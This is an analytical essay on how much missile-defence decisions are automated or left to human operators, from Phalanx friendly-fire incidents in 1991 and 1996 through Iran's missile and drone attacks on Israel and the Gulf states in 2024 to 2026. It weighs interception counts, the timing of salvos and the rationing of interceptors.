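The accounts disagree about when this happened. The Pentagon report places it during the Silkworm attack. The War Zone places it that afternoon, after the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned of a missile. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. If The War Zone is right, there was no missile, and Jarrett's gun targeted chaff that Missouri's crew had correctly fired in response to a false warning.

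According to the Pentagon report, the gun malfunctioned "for some reason." Chaff drifts on the wind, so it is strange that a computer built to find fast missiles classified it as a threat. In manual mode, an operator could have refused to fire. But an operator who had just heard that a missile was coming might well have accepted a recommendation to fire.

### Yugiri, 1996

Five years later a Phalanx shot down an American aircraft, this time on a person's order. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6E attack jet was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. Yugiri's crew was supposed to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire. The gun locked on to the jet instead and set it on fire, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yugiri rescued them.

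A Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem (The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, 1996). But the Japanese investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the jet to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not catching the mistake (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996).

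How much waiting would have helped depends on the length of the tow cable, on which officials disagreed. US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said 100 meters. At the jet's speed of 340 knots (630 km/h), the longer cable would have put the target 23 seconds behind, enough time for the jet to get well clear. The shorter cable would have put it about half a second behind, so even a correct order could have endangered the crew.

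The Yugiri incident is therefore poor evidence against automatic mode. It shows that an order to fire is a weak safeguard if nobody has checked what the gun is aimed at. In good weather, with no missile coming, the officer knew a friendly jet was there and still gave the order too early.

### USS Stark, 1987

Keeping the gun from firing by itself can do far more harm than either accident did. In May 1987 an Iraqi warplane fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Investigators began with the status of the ship's Phalanx, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Military Machine's *Phalanx CIWS last line defense* says the gun was on standby and the crew did not activate it before the missiles hit.

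A source told the Los Angeles Times that jamming and chaff do not help against a missile fired from 11 miles away, because there is too little time. At 290 m/s, that missile would take about a minute to arrive. Missouri's crew kept its guns on standby and switched them to automatic after learning that a missile was coming. Stark's crew could have done the same only if someone had recognized the attack within that minute.

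## Iran's attack on Israel, 13 and 14 April 2024

On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran attacked Israel from its own territory for the first time. Twelve days earlier, an Israeli airstrike on an Iranian compound in Damascus had killed seven officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By Israel's count, Iran responded with about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, which it tried to land all at once. Aircrews had hours to find the drones, but the officers defending against the ballistic missiles had minutes at most.

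Other counts differ slightly. Peter Mitchell, a US air defense officer writing for the Modern War Institute days after the attack, gave 185 drones, 36 cruise missiles and 110 ballistic missiles. JINSA, a Washington group that campaigns for shared missile defenses in the Middle East, puts the number of ballistic missiles at 110 to 130 in *Forged Under Fire* (2025). Israel's military also gave a total of about 350 weapons, according to statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), but that includes what Iran's allies fired from Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen.

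Some of the disagreement is about how to classify weapons. JINSA lists the jet-powered Shahed-238 as a cruise missile, but Israeli missile analyst Tal Inbar counted it as a drone in *A Historic Watershed Moment for Missile Defense* (2024), a panel that MDAA, an American missile defense lobby, held three days after the attack.

### How Iran timed the salvo

A Shahed flying at 180 km/h takes about five and a half hours to cover the roughly 1,000 km between Iran and Israel, while a ballistic missile takes minutes. Iran therefore launched its slowest weapons first. JINSA reconstructs the launch schedule from the weapons' flight times.

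| Time before the planned arrival | What Iran did | What the defenders did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 3 days | Warned neighboring governments | Prepared aircraft, ships and crews |
| 5 to 8 hours | Launched the drones | Sent fighters to meet them |
| 1 to 2.5 hours | Launched the cruise missiles | Added them to the fighters' targets |
| About 12 minutes | Launched the ballistic missiles | Fired interceptors from Israel and from US ships |

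Carter and Kagan think Iran expected to lose nearly all the drones and cruise missiles, and used them to distract the defenders from the ballistic missiles, which carry far more explosive and are harder to stop. For that to work, the drones and cruise missiles had to be close to Israel when the ballistic missiles arrived. If a fighter shoots down a drone over Iraq, the defenders may use up a missile, but the drone can't distract the crew of an Israeli battery hours later.

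### Fighter crews against the drones

By JINSA's rough estimate, Israeli aircraft shot down about half of the roughly 200 drones and cruise missiles, and American and other pilots shot down the rest. US crews shot down 70 to 80. British, French and Jordanian jets also took part. JINSA, which relied partly on anonymous interviews, also reports that Saudi F-15s shot down at least two drones. Saudi Arabia denied direct involvement, according to CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air Conflict, One Week In*.

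The most detailed accounts come from crews of the F-15E, a two-seat American fighter in which the pilot flies and a weapons systems officer works the sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silver Star Airpower* (2025) describes how Major Benjamin Coffey and Captain Lacie Hester picked up 20 to 30 radar contacts heading west. The contacts could have been cars, so Hester pointed the jet's targeting camera at them. She saw open desert with no roads, which meant the contacts were in the air.

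Over northern Iraq, Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Murphy and Major George Welton had a harder time identifying targets, because helicopters were flying at the same speed and height as the drones. They knew that two American F-15s had shot down two US Army helicopters over the same region in 1994. Murphy says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From North Carolina to Shooting Down Drones in 22 Hours* that the crew had to make sure of the target before firing each missile. In both cases, the aircrew identified the target and fired, which they had time to do because the drones were still hours from Israel.

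The F-15E crews ran out of missiles while targets remained. Each jet carried eight, and most of the first jets had fired all of theirs within about 20 minutes. Software that approved shots faster would have made them run out sooner. Coffey and Hester later tried their cannon, with little effect, and other crews used weapons meant for ground targets. Refueling and reloading one jet on the ground, with its engines running, took 32 minutes. Even if every missile had hit, stopping 170 drones would have taken 22 full loads.

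Aircraft without missiles could still help identify targets. After his jet had fired its last missile, Welton found more drones and passed the targets to two British Typhoons. Coffey and Hester, who were also directing other jets, did much the same. But communications were also strained. Major Clayton Wicks, following the fight from the squadron's operations desk, saw a message that an F-16 had no weapons left and realized that command and control could not keep up with the shooting.

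Late in the night, a few remaining drones approached a city. One F-15E fired a missile at them, but the crews did not try again because another shot could have endangered people below. They left the drones to coalition fighters farther back. A rule written in advance might have led to the same decision if it had included a no-fire zone around the city. It would not have helped with the nomads in what had looked like empty desert. Murphy's crew discovered them only when burning drones began to fall and the headlights of 10 to 20 trucks came on.

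These accounts also show that Iran mistimed the attack. Ballistic missiles were passing over the F-15E base, or breaking up near it, while the second patrol was preparing to take off. After takeoff, that patrol was still hunting drones and cruise missiles. At least some of the drones were therefore too far behind the ballistic missiles to distract anyone in Israel from them.

Few of the drones and cruise missiles reached Israel's border. Israeli military spokesman Daniel Hagari said the defenders stopped all the drones and 25 of the cruise missiles outside Israeli airspace, Euromaidan Press reported. JINSA said they stopped every cruise missile before it reached Israel. Inbar said they stopped "almost all" of the drones, so a few may have crossed.

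### Satellites, destroyers and Patriots

Fighters could not stop the ballistic missiles. American satellites detected the launches, and each one set off an alarm in a US Space Force operations center. A crew calculated where the missile was going, and a second experienced operator checked the result before they passed on the warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the crew on duty was newly formed, so its members had to say each step aloud. These crews did not fire any weapons, but they were checking the missiles' tracks from the first minutes of flight.

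US forces shot down six ballistic missiles, according to JINSA. The destroyers USS Arleigh Burke and USS Carney fired SM-3 interceptors, which are designed to hit missiles in space, in the weapon's first combat use. Accounts differ on how many missiles the ships shot down. The War Zone's *USS Carney Destroyed 65 Houthi Targets During Its Cruise* credits them with four but notes that an Israeli journalist disputed the claim, while The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Played Key Role in Protecting Israel From Iranian Missiles* (2024) credits them with as many as seven. JINSA credits a Patriot battery in Iraqi Kurdistan with shooting down another. A Patriot battery at the F-15E base also fired, beside the runway that the second patrol was using.

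It is not public whether a person approved each of these shots. Carney's captain had said he had 9 to 20 seconds against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The ship probably had longer this time, because the missiles came from much farther away and satellites had detected them at launch. But the crew could not have used all twelve minutes, because an SM-3 has to reach its target before the target re-enters the atmosphere.

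Israel's own systems made most of the ballistic missile interceptions. Arrow 3 destroys missiles in space by colliding with them, while Arrow 2 explodes near them in the upper atmosphere. David's Sling covers medium ranges, and Iron Dome stops short-range rockets. Inbar said that Israel used every layer of its air defences and that the two Arrows engaged most of the ballistic missiles far from Israeli airspace. JINSA is less sure that David's Sling took part and thinks Iron Dome was mostly used against rockets that Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, fired at the Golan Heights.

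Brigadier General Shachar Shohat, a former head of Israel's air defenses, told the MDAA panel that the Link 16 data network gave Israeli and American crews a common picture of the air. The Israeli military said its Aerial Control Unit and the air force's operations center managed that picture, according to Ynet's *This is what the IDF control room looked like*.

### How the computer predicts where a rocket will land

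Once a rocket's motor burns out, it follows a path much like that of a thrown ball. A radar that measures its position and speed has nearly everything needed to calculate where it will land. Leaving out air resistance, a rocket at height *h*, rising at speed *v*, will hit the ground after

*t* = (*v* + √(*v*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

seconds, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². Multiplying *t* by the rocket's horizontal speed gives the distance it still has to travel. Suppose a rocket is 2,000 meters up, rising at 200 m/s and moving forward at 300 m/s. It will land in 49 seconds, 14.7 km farther on. If the radar has misjudged the forward speed by 1 percent, the estimate is off by about 150 meters. Real software also allows for air resistance and corrects the estimate as more measurements come in.

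The computer then compares the impact point with a map of the area the battery protects. The system targets a rocket heading for a town and can ignore one heading for a field. Moment's *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018) reports that only about a quarter of the rockets from Gaza landed where they could hurt Israelis. At that rate, a battery would need to stop about 25 of every 100 rockets.

Iron Dome's software evaluates more than 800 possible interceptions for each threat within a few seconds, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. It compares launchers and interception points, avoiding no-fire zones and friendly aircraft, then proposes the best launch option for the operator to approve. The operator can instead pick another option or assign a particular launcher.

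Sorting incoming weapons by where they will land is harder with the types Iran fired in April 2024. Over a 1,500 km flight, an error of 0.1 percent in a ballistic missile's speed moves the predicted impact point by roughly 3 km, which could decide whether the prediction falls on an air base or the desert beside it. Inbar said the Emad, one of the missiles Iran used, has a warhead that can maneuver on the way down, so it might land somewhere other than its early trajectory indicates. Drones and cruise missiles have no fixed impact point, because they fly under power and can turn.

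Arrow crews do not try to intercept every missile. In *'There are nights we'll never forget'*, Lieutenant Colonel Eyal Frankel, who commanded the Arrow battalion, said that missiles sometimes land because the military has decided not to defend an area. One of his officers said the crews know exactly where a missile is heading once they get the alert. That may overstate their accuracy during the first minute of flight, but the estimate would improve long before impact.

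### Who approved the Israeli launches

Israeli officers consistently say that a person decides whether to fire. Ohana says a normal shift in the Arrow control room has a commander and four interception officers. One person decides when and how to launch at a missile, within a policy that political and military leaders set. The policy covers which interceptor to use, where to hit the missile and which areas to protect first. Frankel said it can change hourly.

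In Ynet's *Trigger fingers*, from 2017, three young officers describe earlier interceptions:

- **Patriot, 2014:** Lieutenant Ron Shavit saw a drone coming from Gaza and radioed up to the head of the air force, who gave him permission to fire. He put the time for such a decision at 10 to 45 seconds.
- **Iron Dome, 2017:** Lieutenant Dima Kisilov had four rockets heading for Eilat and took 14 seconds. He first had to rule out birds, and he asked a technician whose screen showed slightly different data.
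- **Arrow, 2017:** Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked saw a missile from Syria, and his team was ready to fire 14 seconds after he called it in. He then decided alone, because the missile could have hit before he reached anyone senior.

Shavit's drone was in a crowded sky and could have been a friendly aircraft, which may be why he asked. An Arrow officer, like the destroyer crews facing Houthi ballistic missiles, rarely has to wonder whether an object is friendly, and has a harder time judging whether it is worth an interceptor.

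A Moment article that draws on interviews with project manager Chanoch Levin describes Iron Dome as deciding by itself whether to fire, because rockets from Gaza would leave less than 15 seconds, too little time for anyone to press a button. But in an interview by Lapidot (2016), defense officials explained why they had kept a person in the decision, and Kisilov said there was "no such thing as auto-pilot." Most likely, Levin's team designed Iron Dome to be able to fire by itself, and the military chose to have its crews approve launches. The military may also have kept an automatic mode for attacks that leave the least time to respond. An Iron Dome officer quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams* said some decisions allow only three to five seconds.

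In 2018 Iron Dome batteries fired about 20 interceptors, worth roughly $1 million, at machine-gun fire from Gaza that the system had mistaken for rockets, according to The Times of Israel's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then head of air defense, blamed "oversensitivity" rather than human or technical error. He told Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, that "we had five seconds to decide." That suggests people approved the launches but had time to do little except trust the system's classification, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

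There is no public evidence that Israel used an automatic mode on the night of 13 April. Frankel said that dozens of people, including senior commanders, came in to work at the computers in the Arrow center, which makes it unlikely that the crew had left the system to run by itself. But he was also arguing for the importance of the crew, complaining that people think of Arrow as purely technological, and the military had prepared the room for the journalists' visit.

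Four officers could have judged each missile only if the missiles arrived far enough apart, and the arrival times are not public. Suppose Israel had to deal with 54 missiles, and four interception officers shared them equally. If the missiles arrived over five minutes, each officer would have had about 22 seconds per missile, more than Kisilov used for his rockets. If they all arrived within one minute, each officer would have had less than five seconds per missile. At that pace, as at Kyiv in May 2023, an officer could have approved every launch but checked very little.

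Software may also have selected which system fired. In March 2026, All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* described that choice as largely automated, under an air force policy that accounts for interceptor stocks and which batteries are active. The process may have been different in April 2024. If it was the same, an officer who approved an Arrow launch was accepting a choice the software had already made under rules set by senior commanders.

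### What the 99 percent counts

On 14 April Hagari said that Israel and its partners had "intercepted 99 percent of the threat." Within days, CSIS pointed out that it was unclear whether this figure included missiles that had failed on their own or landed in uninhabited areas. A US official had estimated that about half of Iran's ballistic missiles failed at launch or in flight, and JINSA reports that half or more malfunctioned.

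The number that got through is also uncertain. USIP reports that four ballistic missiles hit Nevatim, the air base that houses Israel's F-35 fighters. JINSA finds broad agreement on those four, one of which cratered a runway, and cites reports of another four near Ramon air base and one on the Golan Heights. Mitchell, writing earlier, thought only Ramon had taken substantial hits. Satellite images can help count the craters at a base, but they can't show how many missiles were heading for it or whether the defenders chose to let one fall in the desert.

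The table uses Israel's count of weapons, assumes that 60 ballistic missiles failed, and takes four to nine impacts.

| What is counted | Total | Share stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weapons from Iran, with failed missiles counted as stopped | 320 | 97 to 99% |
| All ballistic missiles, with failed missiles counted as stopped | 120 | 93 to 97% |
| Ballistic missiles that did not fail | 60 | 85 to 93% |
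| All weapons from Iran, counting only those shot down | 320 | 78 to 80% |

If only four weapons got through, 99 percent is therefore about right as the share that did not hit Israel, but it is wrong as an interception rate unless far fewer missiles failed than both JINSA and the US official believed. Egozi's *Israeli air defence systems demonstrate high effectiveness against Iranian drones, missiles* applies the figure only to weapons that crossed Israel's borders. That can't be right either, because nearly everything that crossed was a ballistic missile, and four hits out of about 60 would make the rate 93 percent at best.

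The former head of Israel's Arrow program, identified only as R., later gave a lower figure, saying that Arrow had stopped about 86 percent of the ballistic missiles, according to Calcalist's *Star Wars became reality*. If US forces shot down six of the 60 missiles and Arrow engaged the other 54, Arrow would have missed about eight at that rate, close to JINSA's upper count of nine impacts. The match could be a coincidence, since David's Sling may have intercepted some of the missiles Arrow missed.

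Counting every weapon equally also makes the defense look more effective. A Shahed-136 carries about 45 kg of explosive, while the Israeli military said a ballistic missile carried over 880 pounds (400 kg). At 400 kg each, the 120 ballistic missiles would have carried about 48 of the 60 tons that Israel estimated for the whole attack. By explosive weight, four to nine hits mean that 3 to 6 percent got through. This is still an excellent result, and far better than Ukraine's record against ballistic missiles, but several times worse than 1 percent.

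The failure rate also affects the US share of the interceptions. The Maritime Executive, citing a source who spoke to The Intercept, reported that half of *all* Iran's weapons had failed and that US forces had shot down most of the remaining 160. If US forces shot down about 80 drones and six ballistic missiles, their share was 54 percent of 160. But if only ballistic missiles failed, as JINSA's account implies, 260 weapons remained and the US share was about a third. JINSA's account fits better with its own rough estimate that pilots shot down about 200 drones and cruise missiles.

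The damage was small by any of these counts. Falling debris badly injured a young Bedouin girl in southern Israel, and about 31 other people may have hurt themselves on the way to shelters.

### How much warning and allies explain

Mitchell argued that few countries could copy this defense. Israel had a week's notice and had prepared for such an attack for 20 years. The drones had to fly for nearly nine hours through airspace that Israel and its allies controlled, and the United States helped pay for the interceptors. He estimated that the night cost more than $1.5 billion. Iran had also made the defense easier by not jamming radars or attacking air defenses first.

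His argument is strongest for the drones and cruise missiles. Murphy's F-15Es had been in the region for only 22 hours before they took off, and their squadron shot down two dozen drones. Ground crews had been planning to load weapons for ground targets until intelligence reports led them to prepare for an air attack. With one day less of warning, other forces would have had to shoot down those drones. Coffey had also written a guide to hunting drones after his squadron shot down several in the preceding months. JINSA thinks Israel would not have had time to engage everything if the drones and cruise missiles had reached its borders at the same time as the ballistic missiles.

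The coalition was less prepared than the result suggests. Israel and the United States had trained together for years in exercises such as Juniper Cobra. But according to JINSA, General Erik Kurilla, the head of CENTCOM, largely improvised the wider group in the days before the attack. Saudi Arabia agreed to join only shortly before the attack. Qatar supplied raw radar data, and Jordan let Israeli jets fly over its territory. An American-run operations center at Al Udeid air base in Qatar coordinated the aircraft, and CSIS credits this coordination with helping to prevent friendly fire.

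Advance warning and allied help mattered much less against ballistic missiles. The warning gave the US Navy time to move two destroyers into position and let Israel fully staff the Arrow control room, but US forces stopped only about six of the 60 or so missiles that did not fail. Arrow, which Israel operates all year, stopped most of the others. At least as many ballistic missiles malfunctioned as were shot down by all the defenders. If Iran built more reliable missiles and left out the slow drones, fewer missiles would malfunction and most of the allied aircraft would have nothing to shoot at.

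## Larger missile salvos against Israel and the Gulf, October 2024 to 2026

On the evening of 1 October 2024, Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, with no drones or cruise missiles. It used more of its newer, more reliable types than in its April attack, and about 45 missiles came down in Israel, up from nine or ten. Iran fired hundreds more in June 2025, and in the war that began on 28 February 2026 it attacked the Gulf states as well as Israel. By then the defenders were using interceptors much faster than factories could replace them, and had to consider which missiles to let through.

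### Counting the October 2024 attack from a video

American and Israeli intelligence expected the October attack, but once it began the defenders had only the few minutes a ballistic missile takes to arrive, compared with the hours of notice the drones had given in April. Iran also coordinated its launches so closely that Israeli crews could not reload, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts*.

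Neither Israel nor the United States published how many missiles its crews tried to intercept. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) estimates the interception rate from press reports, satellite images and a wide-angle video shot from Amman. It focuses on the Tel Aviv area, where Israel presumably tried to stop every missile. The video shows 45 to 55 missiles descending there, and the paper adds five to ten that interceptors may have destroyed higher up. At least nine or ten hit the area, so the defenses stopped at most 80 to 86 percent.

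Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* gives a second count, which covers the whole country. It uses a video that Jordanian photographer Zaid al-Abbadi filmed facing west from a suburb of Amman. Stacking the frames turns each missile into a streak that points to its target. Arrow 3 interceptors are recognizable because their second stage lights shortly after the first burns out.

| Stage of the attack | Iranian missiles | Basis of the number |
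| --- | --- | --- |
| Launched | 200 | The blog's earlier analysis |
| Still flying after launch failures | 180 | Close to Israel's official count of 181 |
| Descending toward Israel | 165 | Al-Abbadi's video |
| Hit the ground | About 45 | Satellite images, press reports and social media videos |

The video shows 18 Arrow 3 launches. The US Navy said its ships fired about a dozen interceptors, probably too far away to appear in it. Together, these roughly 30 interceptors destroyed at most 15 missiles in space, and fewer if some of those missiles failed on their own. Every engagement may have succeeded if crews fired two interceptors at each missile, but if they fired only one at each, about half or more missed.

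The two studies agree closely, but they are not independent. They appear to use the same video, and nearly all the blog's impact sites come from Fetter and Wright. The agreement is a good check on how Fetter and Wright read the video, but it does little to show whether they missed any impacts, since a missile that landed in empty desert might not have made the news.

At least 32 of the impacts were at Nevatim air base, which stayed open and had no aircraft damaged. Arms Control Wonk estimates that about half of the 165 missiles were heading there and that the defenses stopped 65 percent of them, compared with 80 percent around Tel Aviv. Fetter and Wright suggest that Israel may have let many missiles hit the base to save interceptors for cities, which The Washington Institute also thought possible. The other explanation is that the defenses were saturated, because there were too many missiles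 for the battle management system or too few loaded interceptors.

Both could be true. A crew that can't engage every incoming missile has to let some through, and it is better for those to hit an air base with hardened shelters than an apartment block. The number of interceptors fired to defend Nevatim would help settle the question, but Israel has not released it.

### The twelve-day war, June 2025

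The June 2025 war began with Israeli strikes on Iran and lasted twelve days. JINSA's *Israel Facing Prospect of War With a Depleted Missile Defense* reports that Iran launched 574 missiles. Defenders engaged 322 and intercepted 273, while 49 hit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts about 500 launches and 50 to 60 impacts.

By JINSA's count, the defenders stopped 85 percent of the missiles they engaged, while 91 percent of all the missiles Iran launched were not counted as hits. The rates differ because the defenders did not engage 252 missiles. Many of these probably malfunctioned or were heading for open ground, but Israel may have left some alone because it had too few interceptors. Weiss (2026), in *Israel Shores Up Air Defenses, Expected to Hit Iran Launchers Early*, recalls Israeli media reports that the Air Force had done so.

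No salvo in June was as large as the one in October. Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers and blocking the tunnels where Iran kept its missiles, so the remaining crews fired smaller and less coordinated salvos.

Even so, the defenders used a great many interceptors. In Israel, the United States had placed two batteries of THAAD, a system that destroys ballistic missiles at very high altitude. US officials said that the batteries fired more than 150 interceptors and that Navy ships fired about 80 SM-3s. The THAAD interceptors fired were about a quarter of all those the United States had bought since 2010, and four times as many as it planned to buy in the 2026 fiscal year. Israel published no figures for its own interceptor use. Al-Abbadi's videos show 34 Arrow 3 launches and 39 THAAD launches. At that ratio, 150 THAAD launches would imply about 131 Arrow 3 launches, but the Foreign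 Policy Research Institute has little confidence in that figure because the videos cover only parts of the war.

### The war of 2026

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran responded by firing missiles and drones across the region. *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (The New Arab, 2026) cites an Israeli military count of about 650 ballistic missiles fired at Israel before a ceasefire began on 8 April. Half carried cluster warheads, which open in the air and scatter dozens of small bombs.

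The Gulf states are much closer to Iran and faced mostly short-range missiles and drones. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) totals their official reports through the end of March. Harding's *Iran's 'fire and revenge' attacks falter against Gulf air defences* gives a fuller breakdown for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the first week. The rates for the other Gulf states come from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The estimate of almost 90 percent for Israel comes from the Times of Israel, cited in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war*. The Israeli Air Force gave its own figures on 22 March, according to Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad*.

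| Place and period | Launched | Reported as stopped | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, 28 February to 8 April | About 650 ballistic missiles | Almost 90% | Breaking Defense |
| Israel, 28 February to 22 March | About 440 ballistic missiles | 92% | Ynet |
| UAE, first week | 205 ballistic missiles | 190 (93%), with 13 more falling in the sea | Harding |
| UAE, first week | 1,184 drones | 1,110 (94%) | Harding |
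| Gulf states, to 30 March | Almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 drones | 80 to 90% in some states, after three weeks | Bloomberg Government and CSIS |

Even with 94 percent of drones intercepted, 74 fell inside the UAE in a week. CSIS could not tell whether the Gulf figures included interceptions by US forces, and nobody outside the governments has checked them.

Israel's 92 percent interception rate has the same weakness as its 99 percent rate in April 2024. On 27 March the military's statements still indicated about 92 percent, The New Arab reported, with nine hits by single warheads and 30 by cluster warheads. If those 39 hits were the other 8 percent, Iran had fired about 490 missiles by then, which fits the Air Force's count of 440 five days earlier. The military may therefore have been counting every missile that did not hit a populated area as intercepted, including duds.

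The Gulf defenders had used at least 2,400 interceptors by 30 March, close to their known prewar stocks. That is two for each ballistic missile if none were fired at drones. CSIS says crews generally did not fire Patriots at drones and relied instead on helicopters, jets and short-range ground weapons. Using jets also created a risk of friendly fire, and Harding mentions reports that a Kuwaiti pilot shot down three American F-15s.

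The April ceasefire did not hold, and Iran fired at Israel again on 7 June (Scripps News, *Israel says Iran launched missiles at it in the first such bombardment*, 2026). Three days later the Gulf states said they had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones in total (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). In July Iran and the United States exchanged fire every night for nearly two weeks, and a ballistic missile killed American troops in Jordan during a combined barrage of missiles and drones.

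The Iran war then paused. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) cites a New York Times report that President Trump put off a larger attack partly for fear of using up the remaining interceptors. The Pentagon had estimated in April that US forces had already fired more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors, at over $4 million each. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, told Crissy that no outsider could know whether the shortage was the deciding factor.

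The fighting picked up again in the autumn. On 18 November Iran attacked Kuwait for the first time since September, and Bahrain reported its third interception of Iranian attacks that week, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gulf tensions escalate after US strikes Iranian island* (2026). Iran said it had aimed its drones at Patriot launchers in Kuwait, according to The National's *Iran attacks Kuwait in widening escalation* (2026). In early December the Houthis were firing at Riyadh night after night, and Gulf News' *Middle East War* reported that Saudi-led forces had shot down another drone near the city.

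### Who decides what to let through

Israel has ignored rockets heading for empty fields since it first used Iron Dome. In June 2025, during its war with Iran, it also began weighing how many interceptors it had left. Calcalist's *Israel manages missile interception economy amid ongoing Iranian barrages* reports that the military adopted selective interception within the first two days of the war. It used classified criteria, including how many people lived where the missile would land and whether anything vital to the military or the economy was there.

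According to Ynet, the commander of the Air Force sets the policy and the "air defense array" chooses the weapon. All Israel News claims that the choice is largely automated. The array is the branch of the Air Force that runs the batteries, but a reader could easily take the term to mean a machine. Ynet does not mention automation in this passage. Software very likely recommends a weapon, as Iron Dome's does, but there is little evidence that it makes the final choice.

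Israel keeps its criteria for intercepting missiles secret, but a hypothetical rule shows how software could apply them. Suppose the commander orders crews to engage any missile predicted to land within 3 km of at least 1,000 people, then raises the number to 5,000 as interceptor stocks fall. The software applies the new threshold to every track at once, so a missile heading for a village of 2,000 no longer appears on the officer's screen as a target, and the officer may never notice. The commander accepted that risk hours earlier, without knowing which village it would affect.

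Defenders can also conserve one type of interceptor by firing another. Retired Brigadier General Ran Kochav, who once commanded Israel's air defenses, told Calcalist that if several systems could stop a missile, he would prefer Iron Dome because it was more readily available. In 2026 the military used David's Sling more often against Iranian missiles, after upgrading it to handle them. On the night of 21 March, David's Sling crews fired at missiles heading for Dimona and Arad and missed, and dozens of people were injured. Officials told Ynet that the choice of David's Sling had more to do with interceptor reserves than money. The Air Force denied any systemic failure, noting that David's Sling had stopped the same type of missile before.

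Official statements about rationing interceptors are hard to reconcile. After a missile killed nine people in Beit Shemesh on 1 March, a military official said there was no policy of limiting interceptors and that crews had fired several at the missile, according to a report archived by Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths. The denial of rationing may have been accurate on the second day of the war but less accurate three weeks later.

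Estimates of Israel's stocks also conflict. *Iran War* (Batacchi, 2026) cites a RUSI estimate that Israel had used 81 percent of its Arrow interceptors by late March. But US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the two countries had agreed in advance to use American interceptors against most of the ballistic missiles, which preserved Israel's best interceptors. Both accounts could be right only if Israel began the war with few Arrows. Defense Minister Israel Katz said in April that there were enough, on the same day that a ministerial committee approved faster Arrow production (Globes, *Israel to step up production of Arrow interceptor missiles*).

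The Gulf states have not disclosed who makes these choices, or by what rules. Crews may have deliberately ignored the 13 missiles that fell into the sea off the UAE in the first week, or they may have fired at them and missed.

### Why cluster warheads upset the calculation

Defenders can safely let a missile land in a field only if it has one warhead. Most of the videos of cluster attacks on Israel that Human Rights Watch (2026) studied showed 21 to 25 objects falling with the missile, and two showed at least 65. It also reported that on 9 March, bomblets that probably came from one missile landed up to 13 km apart. A cluster missile aimed at the middle of a field could therefore hit a town 6 km away, and few places in central Israel are that far from houses.

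Ynet reports that defenders cannot tell while a missile is in flight whether it carries a cluster warhead or a single large one. By Breaking Defense's count, about 50 cluster missiles got through and killed ten people, or 0.2 per missile, while at least 16 missiles with single warheads got through and killed 14, or about 0.9 per missile. If software could recognize a cluster warhead early, a commander short of Arrow interceptors might choose to save them for missiles with single warheads.

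Once a cluster warhead opens, 7 or 8 km up, Arrow can no longer intercept it, and crews face dozens of small targets. An Iron Dome launcher holds 20 interceptors, so firing one at each of 25 bomblets would take more than a full launcher. Kochav said crews could stop a small portion of the bomblets, which was "better than nothing."

Human Rights Watch mentions reports that Israel does not try to intercept cluster munitions at all, in order to save interceptors. Israeli officials described a narrower policy, in which crews sometimes let some or all of the bomblets fall after the warhead had opened, because bomblets seldom hurt people in shelters. A military spokesman said crews still tried to hit the missiles themselves as high up as possible (Al-Monitor, 2026). The officials' account makes more sense, since one successful Arrow interception in space stops every bomblet at once.

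### Reaction speed or stocks

The October 2024 attack is the best case for more automation. If the 165 missiles arrived over ten minutes and the four interception officers of a normal Arrow shift shared them equally, each officer would have had about 15 seconds per missile, roughly what Israeli officers had needed for earlier interceptions. If the missiles arrived over five minutes, each would have had about seven seconds. At that pace, approving launches one at a time could have let missiles through at Nevatim. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly writes that "every second counts" when allies pass data to each other.

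Iran's attacks on radars strengthen this case. Breaking Defense reports damage to an early warning radar in Qatar and at least one missile defense radar in Jordan. Software has to separate warheads from spent boosters before defenders can sensibly fire, and this takes longer when there are more objects in the air and fewer radars tracking them. If they run out of time, defenders may fire at boosters too.

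But the defenders in October may also have run out of loaded interceptors, since Iran's timing kept them from reloading. In that case, faster approval would have emptied the launchers sooner. It is unknown whether slow approval or a shortage of loaded interceptors limited the defense of Nevatim first.

The 2026 war is stronger evidence that speed was not the main problem. After the first two days Iran stopped firing large salvos, so crews had more time for each missile. About 66 of 650 missiles still got through, or 10 percent, compared with 49 of 574, or 9 percent, in June 2025. If slow approval had been letting missiles through, that share should have fallen. The comparison is rough, because Iran was using more cluster warheads and Israel was saving its Arrow interceptors. But people in Dimona and Arad had several minutes' warning and the crews there did fire, so an automatic mode would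 only have launched the same David's Sling interceptors a little earlier.

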